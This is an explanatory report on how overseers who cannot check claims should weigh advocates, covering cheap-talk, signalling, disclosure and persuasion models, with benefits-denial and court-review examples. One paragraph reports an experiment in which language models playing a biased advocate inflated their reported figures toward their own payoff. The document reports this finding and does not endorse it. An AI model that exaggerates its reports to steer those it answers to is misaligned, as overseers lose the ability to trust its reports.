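# Overseers who cannot verify reasons, and how they respond to loud advocates

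## Who oversees whom, and what can the overseer not check?

An overseer reviews one party's decisions on behalf of another. Legislatures appoint auditors to watch government offices, company owners hire supervisors to watch the staff, and courts review the rulings of technical regulators. The overseer usually knows less about the matter than the person under review. Applicants, firms, campaigners and rival experts tell her which decisions to overturn, and she cannot check much of what they say. Economists have studied this situation through principal-agent theory and signalling, and philosophers as the problem of how a layperson should choose between experts. Much of their work bears on when such an overseer will side with whoever is loudest, and when she is right to.

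### The chain of oversight

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, models oversight as a chain with three tiers. The principal, at the top, is the party whose interests the oversight serves. The agent, at the bottom, does the productive work. The supervisor is between them, and his only job in the model is to obtain information about the agent that the principal lacks. Tirole's examples, from top to bottom, include shareholder, manager and worker; government, defence department and contractor; and restaurant owner, maître d' and waiter. In this report, the supervisor is the overseer, and the agent is the decision-maker when his work consists of rulings or judgments. A fourth party, the advocate, is anyone who tries to move the overseer towards a result. The decision-maker can be an advocate for himself, and the people his decisions affect can be advocates too.

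In US unemployment insurance, state agencies decide who receives benefits, and the federal Department of Labor checks the accuracy of their decisions on the public's behalf. Workers and their former employers are the advocates, and each gives an account of why the job ended. O'Rourke (2025) reports in *Workers Denied* that between 9 and 19 percent of all denials over the previous ten years were improper, meaning that the law and the facts entitled the worker to benefits.

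In Tirole's example of a firm, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the owner can reward him only for delivery because she cannot observe quality in time. She therefore employs a production engineer to inspect a sample and report how many parts are bad. The worker wants a favorable report, and Tirole's concern was that he and the engineer might make a private deal. In the extreme version of the model, this makes the engineer's reports so worthless that the owner does better not to hire him. But an honest engineer can check a part by measuring it, an advantage many overseers lack.

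### Facts she cannot check, reasoning she cannot follow

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other. He distinguished the statements in an expert's argument that an outsider can verify from those that only a specialist can. He added that the novice is also badly placed to judge whether the evidence, if true, supports the conclusion. An overseer can have either problem without the other.

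Suppose a worker says her employer laid her off, and the employer says she quit without good cause. The law gives a clear answer to anyone who knows which account is true, but the overseer was not there. In another case, the overseer might have every wage record, with nobody disputing them, and still be unable to follow how the agency got from those records to a refusal, because the decision depends on rules about which quarters of earnings count and when the agency must try an alternative set of quarters.

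In 2023, California often made the right decision through a faulty process. According to O'Rourke, 97.45 percent of the state's denials for insufficient earnings or hours contained an error, but only 25.58 percent were improper. In nearly three quarters of the denials with errors, the agency had mishandled the alternative quarters but still correctly denied the claim. A reviewer who checked only whether each worker deserved the money would have missed most of these errors.

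A decision is opaque when the overseer can see it but cannot follow the reasoning behind it. This can happen because the reasoning is technically difficult or because the decision-maker does not disclose it. A federal rule now requires American health insurers to publish how often they refuse to authorise treatment in advance and how often patients overturn those refusals on appeal, with the first reports due in March 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public prior authorization data short on insight*, which summarises an analysis by the health-policy organisation KFF, insurers may combine the figures for all treatments and need not give their reasons for refusing.

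"Cannot check" usually means that the overseer lacks the resources to check every file. The Department of Labor finds out which denials were wrong in a random sample of at least 150 cases a year in each state for each of three kinds of denial. Its reviewers read the files and conduct fresh interviews. The sampling continues, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) gives the states their procedures for completing the 2025 cases. Nobody proposes to reinvestigate every denial in the country, so for most files the overseer has to rely on what people tell her.

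### What kind of message is it?

Information is hard if the overseer can check it and soft if she cannot. For example, a payslip that she can compare with bank records is hard, while a worker's recollection of a conversation with his foreman is soft. Writers on finance use the terms differently. In *Information*, Liberti and Petersen (2019) define hard information as quantitative, easy to store and possible to pass on impersonally. The difference matters because a precise figure can look checkable when it is not. A lobbyist's forecast that a rule will destroy 4,300 jobs, for instance, is hard in their sense but soft to an overseer who has no way to test it.

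Cheap talk consists of claims that take no money or effort to make, bind nobody and cannot be checked. Such claims can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company that must place a new employee, Sally, in either a demanding job or an undemanding one, without knowing her ability. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the company can ask her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, the company learns nothing from her claim to have high ability, since she would make it either way.

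She might then turn to a costly signal, an action that is informative because only some kinds of people find it worth taking. The standard case is Michael Spence's model of education, described in *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007). An employer can see schooling but not ability. If study comes more easily to able workers, they may find a degree worth the effort when less able workers do not, and the employer can then infer ability from the degree. A degree that was equally hard and equally rewarding for everyone would reveal nothing about ability, however hard it was.

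The solution to these models is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing its own strategy alone. When Sally wants the better job whatever her ability, there is an equilibrium in which she always claims to have high ability and the company always ignores the claim. Calling an outcome an equilibrium does not endorse it, and Farrell and Rabin regard some equilibria as absurd predictions of how people would behave.

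### Four ways of being loud

Loudness is how much pressure a message puts on the overseer, regardless of what it proves. Advocates can be loud through their numbers, the cost of their advocacy, their confidence or their publicity. The value of each as evidence depends on something different, so an overseer who treats them as one quantity will misread them.

The number of people speaking up matters most when they have looked into the matter separately. Goldman gives the counter-example of a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes, so that even a thousand of them add nothing to his word. In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects Goldman's general principle that opinions add no weight unless they are independent. Coady has a point, because a follower who would have balked at an absurd claim adds a little weight by not balking. The weight of the extra voices depends on how likely they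 would have been to join in if the claim had been false.

An advocate's spending shows first that he wants the result and can afford to pursue it. It supports his claim only if spending benefits advocates more when they are right. Sobel's example of a celebrity endorsement is a mixed case. A good product may find endorsers more easily, but the manufacturer has probably paid for the praise, and the celebrity may not use the product.

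An expert's confidence can also mislead. Goldman allows that a quick, smooth answer may suggest that the expert has already thought the objection through, but warns that practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound just as polished without the knowledge. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's observation that demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay well for it, as they do in adversarial courts.

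Unlike the other three, publicity changes the overseer's own position. Once a grievance is in the newspapers, her superiors and critics know of it too, and ignoring it becomes riskier for her whether or not it is justified. Publicized grievances can be justified. Press accounts of misconduct by anti-gang officers in Los Angeles in the 1990s helped bring about a stricter system. Under it, the police department went from investigating 50 to 70 percent of complaints to investigating all of them, according to Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective*. The coverage supplied both evidence and pressure, and it is hard to tell afterwards how much each contributed.

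### One hundred denials

In an invented example, a benefits office issues 100 denials, of which 20 are wrong. The overseer knows that proportion, perhaps from past samples, but not which denials are wrong. Wrongly denied applicants complain with probability 0.8, and rightly denied applicants with probability 0.1.

| | Complain | Stay silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly denied | 16 | 4 | 20 |
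| Rightly denied | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Before anyone writes in, each file has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. Of the 24 applicants who complain, 16 have good cause, so a complaint raises the chance to 16/24, or about 67 percent. Silence lowers it to 4/76, about 5 percent. This is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(wrong, given a complaint) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 0.67

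The same calculation is quicker in odds. The odds that a denial is wrong start at 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. A complaint is 8 times as probable when the denial is wrong (0.8) as when it is right (0.1), so its likelihood ratio is 8. Multiplying the starting odds by 8 gives 2 to 1, which is again 67 percent. If the rightly denied also complained with probability 0.8, the ratio would be 1, and the overseer would receive 80 letters, each of which left the odds at 1 to 4.

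The share of denials that are wrong also matters. If only 10 of the 100 were wrong, near the bottom of the range O'Rourke reports, the office could expect 8 justified complaints and 9 unjustified ones, so slightly more than half of the complaints would be unjustified.

The effect of loudness depends on the same ratio. Suppose that half of the 16 wronged complainants write furious letters, and so do six of the eight who were not wronged, because they have little else to offer. A furious complaint is then right in 8 cases out of 14, or 57 percent, and a calm one in 8 out of 10. Fury counts against the writer here, though a furious complaint is still far better evidence than silence. With different proportions, fury would count in his favour. The overseer cannot tell which is the case from a letter's tone unless she knows whether wronged complainants are more likely than others to write furious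 letters.

### Why a lasting tilt needs explaining

A fully rational overseer who knew these rates could not be fooled on average. She would expect 16 wrong denials among the 24 complaints and 4 among the 76 files without one, which adds up to the 20 that exist. If people who had been rightly denied began to complain more, she would give complaints less weight. Farrell and Rabin describe ordinary listeners as doing something similar. They take words at their usual meaning and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" In Kartik's model, where lying makes the sender worse off, senders almost always exaggerate, and a rational listener expects it.

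Buyers on eBay appear to have applied such a discount. *Does Cheap Talk Affect Market Outcomes? (2019)* examines listings from 2005 and 2006 in which sellers promised charitable donations that nobody could verify. These listings were less likely to sell, mainly in the months after Hurricane Katrina, when verifiable charity listings were also plentiful. Their sellers also had lower quality ratings than sellers whose donations buyers could verify. The listings that did sell fetched higher prices, so perhaps not every buyer was sceptical.

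If listeners can discount what advocates tell them, there are four main possible explanations for an overseer who still favours loud advocates more than their messages justify. First, information may be lost, because a biased expert can credibly pass on only an imprecise version of what he knows, and even a rational overseer must act on that version. Second, her incentives, or those of the officials below her, may differ from the principal's. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) shows how officials may grant unjustified demands to avoid a complaint. Third, she may mistake confidence or repetition for proof. Fourth, she may correctly judge every message she reads but not have time to read them all.

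*Economics of Information Overload* (Conversable Economist, 2015) quotes at length from the classic account of that shortage of time, a 1971 essay by Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics. Simon observed that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, much as rabbits use up lettuce, and so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He added that most of the burden of information falls on the recipient. When an advocate sends more pages, the overseer spends more hours reading them. Simon protected himself against fast talkers with his father's rule, "Never sign in the presence of a salesman", which gave him until the next day to find the hole in the argument.

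An overseer with a hundred files does not have time to think each one over, so some reliance on complaints is sensible. If she can reopen 24 denials, choosing those that drew a complaint will uncover 16 errors, while choosing at random will uncover about five. However, the four wronged applicants who did not complain will get no hearing. If she had time for only ten files, she would find eight errors by opening the ten calm complaints, but on average fewer than six by opening ten of the furious ones.

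## What can an overseer learn from claims that cost nothing?

The benefits overseer could learn from complaints because wronged applicants complained more often than the others. She can learn less from an advocate who can make any claim without penalty and knows how she will react to each one. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that such an advocate can credibly tell her only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

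### One advocate and one number

Suppose the overseer must set a figure between 0 and 1, say the share of a disputed claim that an agency should pay. The right figure, ω, is equally likely to lie anywhere in that interval. The advocate knows it and she does not. She wants her choice, a, to equal ω, while he wants it to equal ω + b, where b is his bias. Each loses the square of the distance from the result he or she wants:

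overseer's loss = (a − ω)²

advocate's loss = (a − ω − b)²

Both of them know all of this, including the size of b.

Suppose b = 1/20 and the true figure is 0.40. If she believed every figure he gave, he would report 0.45 and get what he wanted. If she subtracted 0.05 from every figure, he would report 0.50. Whatever discount she applies, he has a reason to add a little more, so his reports can't reliably reveal the exact figure for any bias above zero.

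Ranges can survive because a false report then moves her choice by a jump, which may be larger than the advocate wants. Suppose one range runs from t₀ to t₁ and the next from t₁ to t₂. On hearing a range, she does best to choose its midpoint. An advocate whose true figure is exactly t₁ must be indifferent between the two midpoints, or else advocates just to one side of t₁ would switch their report. He is indifferent when the result he wants lies halfway between them:

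t₁ + b = ½ [ (t₀ + t₁)/2 + (t₁ + t₂)/2 ]

which rearranges to

t₂ − t₁ = (t₁ − t₀) + 4b

Each range is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b. With b = 1/20 the difference is 0.2, so at most three ranges fit in the interval, and three fill it if the first is 0.133 wide.

| The advocate reports | The truth lies between | Width | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 and 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
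| Middle | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| High | 0.467 and 1 | 0.533 | 0.733 |

The strongest claim must also be the vaguest, or advocates would exaggerate. An advocate whose true figure is 0.45 would like the overseer to choose 0.50. If he reports "middle", her choice will be 0.20 too low for him, and if he reports "high", it will be 0.23 too high, so he truthfully reports "middle". If "high" covered a narrower range with a low enough midpoint, he would report "high" instead.

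The overseer is right on average about advocates who report "high", so their bias makes her decisions less precise but doesn't skew them overall. The strongest cases suffer, because an advocate whose true figure is 0.99 gets 0.733, the same as one whose figure is 0.47. The advice still helps her, since her average squared error is 0.016 with three ranges and 0.083 if she hears nothing. The vagueness also hurts the advocate, whose average loss would fall from 0.018 to 0.0025 if he could commit to always reporting his true figure.

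As the bias b grows, claims can distinguish fewer ranges. At b = 1/8 there are at most two, divided at 0.25, and at b = 1/4 or above the overseer learns nothing from the claims. Repeated interaction can weaken this effect. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), where the same two parties talk repeatedly, the overseer eventually chooses a compromise between her ideal and the other party's, and the compromise favours her.

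### Why forceful words wear out

Whatever the bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the overseer ignores the advocate and chooses 0.5, much as the company ignored Sally's claims. Economists call this babbling. Because the overseer isn't listening, the advocate has no reason to choose his words carefully, which in turn gives her no reason to listen. The theory does not determine which equilibrium a given pair will play. The three ranges are the most that talk can convey at that bias, and a real overseer may learn less.

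The same reasoning explains why a stronger vocabulary does not help. Suppose advocates use "serious" for the middle range and "catastrophic" for the high one, and someone coins "apocalyptic" for cases above 0.8. The overseer responds to "apocalyptic" with 0.9 and to "catastrophic", which now covers 0.467 to 0.8, with 0.633. An advocate at 0.75 would like 0.80, which is closer to 0.9 than to 0.633, so he writes "apocalyptic". Others at lower values then do the same. Because at most three ranges are stable at this bias, the new word either becomes a synonym for an old one or replaces a milder one.

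### Rivals who know only their own case

Often several advocates approach the overseer at once, each with his own project. *Competitive Cheap Talk* (Li, Rantakari and Yang, 2014) gives the example of an economics department that can hire one person. The theorists know how good their candidate is, the macroeconomists know how good theirs is, and the chair knows neither. Each group gains something extra if its own candidate is hired, but both also benefit from getting the better colleague.

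That shared benefit limits how far they will exaggerate. Suppose the theorists' candidate is worth 0.5 to everyone and a win is worth an extra 0.1 to them. They would like to beat any rival worth less than 0.6, but would rather lose to a better one. In equilibrium each group again reports only a range, and the two groups' cut-offs alternate up the scale. The chair only needs to compare the candidates, so fine detail from one side doesn't help if the other side is vague. When one group becomes less biased, both convey more. Adding rival groups with the same bias also makes each group convey more, because an exaggerated claim becomes more likely to defeat a better candidate.

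*Project selection with biased advice* (Martínez-Carrasco, Schmidbauer and Hamman, 2025) reports a laboratory test of a harsher version, in which a losing advocate gets nothing however good the winning project is. In the basic treatment, two advocates each drew a project worth $2 with probability 0.9 or $10 with probability 0.1, and told the overseer it was "high" or "low". She could take one project, with she and its advocate each receiving its value, or refuse both and wait for new draws.

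An advocate with a poor project may be honest because he hopes for a better one later. Suppose a poor project pays $2 and his rival is honest. Lying wins with probability 0.95, so it is worth $1.90. Admitting that the project is poor keeps the game going with probability 0.9, after which he has an even chance of eventually winning $10, so honesty is worth $4.50. If a poor project pays $5, lying is worth $4.75, which is more than honesty.

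The first experiment had 277 participants, who played once. In the second, 154 people played the advocate ten times each, with changing partners. Advocates with poor projects told the truth 70 to 80 percent of the time where the theory allowed an honest equilibrium, and 40 to 50 percent of the time where it predicted babbling, meaning claims that carry no information. Adding a third advocate reduced honesty by 13 percentage points in the first experiment and 21 in the second. Li and his colleagues predict the opposite effect for advocates who share in the winner's success. An overseer who wants honesty from competing departments should therefore find out whether the losers gain anything when the best project wins.

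More than half of the overseers accepted the first "high" they heard. A cleverer 11 to 14 percent refused everything for several rounds until they saw which advocate sometimes admitted to a poor project, and then believed that advocate's next "high".

### Advice that leans towards what already looks good

An adviser can distort his advice even when he and the overseer rank the projects the same way. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) describe an adviser who knows the value of every project but gains nothing if the overseer chooses none of them. In their example, project one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability, and project two is worth 4 or 6. Suppose doing nothing is worth 5.2 to the overseer.

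If the adviser always named the better project, the overseer would know that project one was worth 7 whenever he named it. If he named project two, she would learn only that it was worth 4 or 6, an average of 5, and she would refuse. So when the projects are worth 1 and 4, the adviser is tempted to recommend the first and get 1 instead of nothing. In equilibrium he does this in a third of such cases. The overseer always accepts project one and accepts project two with probability 1/4, which makes him indifferent between a certain 1 and a quarter chance of 4.

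The adviser sometimes holds back project two when it is worth only 4, which raises its average value when he does recommend it to 5.2, just enough for the overseer to consider it. He leans towards project one although its average value is 4 and project two's is 5, because her decision depends on how good an option looks once he has recommended it. She knows about the distortion but cannot remove it by being more sceptical, since her reluctance causes it. Che and colleagues find that even the best decision rule she could commit to in advance reduces this pandering without ending it.

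### A crowd of unidentified voices

In the models so far, the overseer knows who is speaking and what he wants. Banerjee and Somanathan drop that assumption in *A Simple Model of Voice* (2001). In their model, a leader chooses a policy for a group whose members disagree about which of two states of the world is true. At most one member finds a piece of evidence, and it can point in only one direction, say to the right. Members report to the leader privately, and she cannot tell a moderate from a zealot.

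If the leader can verify reports, speaking up moderates policy. The members keenest to pass on evidence are those on the right, and a leader on the left has the most to learn from them. If she cannot verify reports, members far enough to the right will claim to have evidence whether they have it or not. In a large group, their claims make a true report impossible to detect. If there are 1,000 members, each with a 30 percent chance of being someone who would make the claim regardless, the leader expects about 300 false reports. That number typically varies by about 14 either way, so she could not notice one more.

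The exception is a leader who is already close to the right-hand extreme. Hardly anyone wants to push her further right, so hardly anyone lies to her, and she can believe what she hears, which moves her further right. A leader at the opposite extreme knows that almost everyone would gain by inventing evidence, so she discounts it all. In large mixed groups, then, people can believe each other's claims only when they already agree, and this communication makes policy more extreme.

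The result depends on evidence being scarce. The wrongly denied applicants each knew about their own case, so the number of genuine complaints would grow with the caseload, and the overseer could see which file each one concerned. Neither is true of a thousand anonymous letters about a single disputed fact. Banerjee and Somanathan also find that making it harder to speak can increase what the leader learns. It silences some members who have evidence, but it can also deter those who would have made it up.

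### Small penalties and credulous listeners

All these models let people lie for free. Suppose instead that the advocate with the single number pays a small penalty, c/2 times the square of the gap between the figure he reports and the truth, and that he may name any figure, even one far above 1. Exact communication then becomes possible again. If he always inflates by the same amount, k, she can subtract k and recover the truth. He has no reason to inflate further once the gain from nudging her choice upwards, 2b, equals the extra penalty, ck. So

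k = 2b/c

With b = 1/20, the advocate adds 1 to every figure when c = 0.1 and 10 when c = 0.01. Weakening the penalty makes him exaggerate so much more that his total penalty, 2b²/c, rises from 0.05 to 0.5, at which point he would be better off if the overseer ignored him.

Two papers find this pattern in richer settings. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, assume that language describes the facts imperfectly and that the advocate also dislikes leaving his listener with a false belief. As the cost of lying shrinks towards zero, his reports come close to revealing everything he knows, while his exaggeration and its total cost to him grow without limit. They expect that an advocate who could stay silent probably would. Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, measures the cost of lying against a benchmark only the advocate sees, such as an analyst's own valuation model. When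 the cost is tiny, his reports again reveal nearly everything he knows, but when it is exactly zero, they again convey only ranges.

A token penalty may not be enough to make advocates informative, because that result requires unlimited room to exaggerate and many forms have a top score. When messages have a ceiling, as in Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, advocates with weak cases can remain distinguishable while those with strong cases cluster at the top. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) finds that as the penalty for misreporting approaches zero, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk. The overseer also has to know the advocate's bias and penalty to subtract the right amount of exaggeration.

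Credulous listeners can limit an advocate's exaggeration, as a penalty does. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) studied costly talk to listeners who may be credulous, and a version of their idea works in the model above without a penalty. Suppose the advocate thinks there is a probability q that the overseer will take his figure literally. He does not want her to go too far, so he stops inflating at k = b/q. The less likely he thinks she is to be credulous, the more he misleads her if she is. With b = 1/20 and q = 0.1, he adds 0.5. A sophisticated overseer subtracts it and learns the exact truth, while a credulous one errs by 0.5.

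Language models have inflated their claims in this predictable way. In *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), eight models played the advocate in the Crawford-Sobel game. Their biases ran from 0.01, where theory allows at most seven ranges, to 0.12, where it allows two. The models mostly reported the true figure plus their bias, which anyone who knows the bias can subtract. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. However, their listener was a statistical procedure fitted to their own messages, and with that listener vagueness would have given them a lower payoff than the truth did. The experiment therefore doesn't show how they would behave when vagueness would raise their payoff.

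### People tell more truth, and believe more, than theory predicts

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) tested the original model on human subjects, mostly undergraduates in Los Angeles. The advocate saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it. The overseer then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The overseer earned most by matching the true number, and the advocate earned most if the overseer overshot it by a known amount, called the bias. No two people were paired more than once. The table gives the predicted correlations in the most informative equilibrium, followed by the observed ones.

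| Bias | Truth and message | Message and choice | Truth and choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.54 | 0.00 / 0.21 |

Messages carried less information as the advocate's bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But at the largest bias, where their theory predicts that messages carry no information and overseers ignore them, the messages were still informative and overseers relied on them. When an advocate with that bias said "5", the true number averaged 3.25, and it was 1 in 44 percent of cases.

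A shrewd overseer could have profited from this, but the overseers in the experiment lost points by it. At the largest bias, they averaged 65.8 points a round, while ignoring every message and choosing 5 should have earned them about 71.6. Advocates averaged 36.9 points, compared with the 29.5 they would have earned by babbling. Cai and Wang found no clear sign that people learned to do better over a session of 31 rounds.

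About three quarters of the subjects could be sorted into types. Some advocates always told the truth, and some overseers always believed what they heard. Slightly more strategic advocates named the number they wanted the overseer to choose, and slightly more strategic overseers subtracted the bias from whatever they were told. Subtracting works well against an advocate who inflates and badly against an honest one, and overseers couldn't know which they faced because the pairing was random.

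## Do stated reasons help an overseer who cannot check them?

The advocates in Cai and Wang's experiment could only name a number, but most real advocates also give reasons. They produce documents, commission tests or explain what the known facts mean, and officials do the same when they defend a decision under review. Reasons help an overseer greatly if she can check them. Otherwise, she may still learn something from the effort or expense of producing them, but whoever supplies them has several ways to influence her decision.

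### What silence reveals when the facts can be checked

Take again the overseer who must decide what share of a disputed claim to pay. Suppose the right share is equally likely to be any of ten figures, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. The advocate wants the overseer to pay as much as possible, and he holds a document that proves which figure is right. He can withhold the document but cannot forge one.

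If every advocate kept quiet, she would pay the average, 0.55. Anyone whose document proves 0.6 or more would do better by showing it. Once they do, she knows that the silent ones have figures of 0.5 or less, and she pays them 0.3. The advocates at 0.4 and 0.5 then show their documents, which lowers her estimate for the rest to 0.2. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the advocate at 0.1 has nothing to gain by speaking.

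Milgrom (1981) proved the result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who may conceal facts about his product but may not misstate them, and he credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. The salesman can always show everything, so the buyer's estimate after his report is never lower than it would be under full disclosure. But a rational buyer is right on average, so her estimate can't be too high in some cases unless it is too low in others. It must therefore always equal the full-disclosure estimate. The salesman discloses because the buyer assumes that anything he withholds is as bad as it could be.

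The first step of the proof fails when the overseer cannot check the advocates' reasons. In that step, an advocate at 0.6 leaves the silent group by doing something that an advocate at 0.2 cannot copy. If the overseer can't tell a genuine document from an invented one, or can't follow either, both advocates can give her the same pages, and what they submit is cheap talk.

The overseer also has to know that an advocate has something to withhold. Milgrom's buyer can detect any concealment. Suppose instead that half the advocates at every true figure have no document, and the overseer cannot tell them from advocates who are hiding one. Silence no longer implies a weak case, because many silent advocates have good ones. In equilibrium, advocates whose documents prove 0.4 or less hide them, and she pays every silent advocate about 0.46. An advocate whose true figure is 0.1 gets more than four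 times that, while an honest one with a strong case and no document gets too little.

How much an overseer can learn from stated reasons also depends on how much time she has. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. He shows her the most favourable ones, and she assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Similarly, if an overseer had time to read only five of a company's forty inspection reports, the company would show her the best five. She would not be fooled on average, but she would know only that the other thirty-five were no better than the worst of the five she read.

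Real listeners are less suspicious than those in Milgrom's model. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected listeners to react, and their expectations were correct on average. Many listeners were not sceptical enough about information they had not been shown, at least without repeated feedback. An overseer who rarely finds out how her old cases turned out gets little such feedback.

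### An honest test that the advocate designed

An advocate who must report every result truthfully can still choose which test to run. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the full outcome.

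With no investigation, she acquits everyone. With one that reveals the whole truth, she convicts 30 defendants in 100. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three sevenths of the innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are not, so

P(guilty, given an incriminating result) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

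which is just enough to convict.

| Investigation | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Fully revealing | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that 70 percent are innocent. She understands the investigation perfectly and knows why the prosecutor designed it that way. Each verdict is the best she can give on the evidence, yet she is right no more often than if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. The prosecutor gains because her decision is all or nothing. He loses nothing when a result clears a defendant, since she would have acquitted that defendant anyway, and he can design the investigation so that a larger group of defendants only just meets her standard for conviction.

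A higher standard of proof would make the prosecutor bring better evidence, even if the judge were no better at reading it. In this example, the highest conviction rate he can reach is the prior probability of guilt divided by the probability she requires. If the law made her require 0.9, he could get at most 33 convictions in 100 cases, and only about three would be of innocent people. The rule would have to bind her, because otherwise she would convict anyone who was more likely guilty than not, and he would go back to the weaker test.

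This assumes that she knows the test's error rates. An overseer who can't follow the method might think it incriminates one in seven innocent people when it actually incriminates three in seven. She would then think a flagged defendant is 75 percent likely to be guilty, when the true probability is 50 percent. If the prosecutor could run several tests in private and report only one, she would also face the problem of the hidden documents.

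### Agreed facts and a better story

Sometimes people agree on the facts but disagree about what they mean. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) describes listeners who can't devise interpretations themselves but can judge how well a proposed one fits what they already know. They adopt the proposed interpretation that makes the known facts most probable.

In one example, an investor considers a founder whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. On the simplest account, the founder has had the same chance of success, θ, every time, and before seeing the record the investor thought every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. That account predicts that the sixth company will succeed with probability 57 percent. The founder prefers to say that something changed after the second failure, so that only the last three companies count. His account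 predicts 80 percent, and it also fits the record better:

same chance throughout: ∫ θ³(1 − θ)² dθ = 1/60, or 1.7 percent

change after the second company: ∫ (1 − θ)² dθ × ∫ θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3 percent

The investor therefore believes the founder, even if the first account is true and someone has already told it to her.

Cases like this are common. A count of all 32 possible records of five companies shows that even when the chance of success never changes, some story with a single turning point fits better than the truth 17 times in 30. The storyteller has an advantage because he sees the record before deciding where to put the turning point. A careful listener would correct for that. If she gave equal weight to a change after each of the first four companies, the turning-point story's advantage would be about 2.3 to 1 instead of 5 to 1. If she also believed beforehand that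 only one founder in ten changes in this way, she would conclude that a change was about 20 percent likely.

The listeners in the model make neither correction. Schwartzstein and Sunderam defend this assumption by noting that even social scientists find it hard to allow for an analyst having tried many hypotheses. They also report that their main results hold qualitatively when listeners apply a stricter standard to biased speakers or average over the accounts they hear. A longer record does not necessarily protect listeners, because it gives speakers more places to claim that this time is different.

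The better a story fits the facts, the less it can change an overseer's mind, because facts that seem unsurprising give her little reason to revise her view. Nobody can persuade a basketball fan that a player is the next LeBron James because he made one free throw, since ordinary players make free throws constantly. Competition pushes storytellers towards accounts that fit the evidence so well that it changes few minds. An overseer who hears rival experts explain away the same bad inspection report may keep roughly the opinion she started with, although the report should have worried her.

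### Paying for reasons that the court cannot judge

American courts face the overseer's problem whenever they review a technical regulation. Most judges are generalist lawyers, so they examine whether the agency has explained the rule well enough, rather than whether the rule is right. Lawyers call this hard look review. In *Sierra Club v. Costle*, a 1981 case about emissions from coal-fired power plants, the court upheld the rule in a 110-page opinion, about 45 pages of which covered the agency's evidence and arguments.

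Critics doubt that having judges read an agency's explanation achieves much. The agency's lawyers may write the explanation after others have made the decision, and judges who don't understand the subject won't understand the explanation either. The scholar Martin Shapiro wrote, "Courts cannot take a hard look at materials they cannot understand." Critics also say the process takes time and staff.

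Stephenson (2006), in *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, accepts these objections for the sake of argument and builds his case on the last one. Judges who cannot assess an explanation's content can still see its length, detail and polish, so they can roughly estimate how much work went into it. An agency that puts a lot of work into defending a rule must expect a lot from it. If the court and the agency want broadly similar things, the court has some reason to expect the same.

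In his example, OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, is considering a limit on a pollutant. The limit will save between 0 and 20 lives a year. OSHA knows the true number, but as far as the court knows, every number in that range is equally likely. OSHA thinks the rule is worthwhile if it saves at least 6 lives, while the court wants at least 12. On its own information, the court expects the rule to save 10 and would reject it. But once OSHA issues the rule, the court can infer that it saves at least 6. The average of the remaining range, 6 to 20, is 13, so the court upholds the rule without reading any explanation.

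Suppose the court wanted 15 instead. The bare decision would no longer be enough. Now let OSHA prepare a record whose cost, x, is measured in lives: at x = 4, the work is as much of a sacrifice to OSHA as giving up a rule's power to save four people. OSHA will bother only if the rule saves at least 6 + x lives, so the court's estimate becomes

expected lives saved = (6 + x + 20) / 2

At x = 4 this is 15, and the court upholds the rule. The court has learned something from the thousands of pages, even though it didn't understand any of them.

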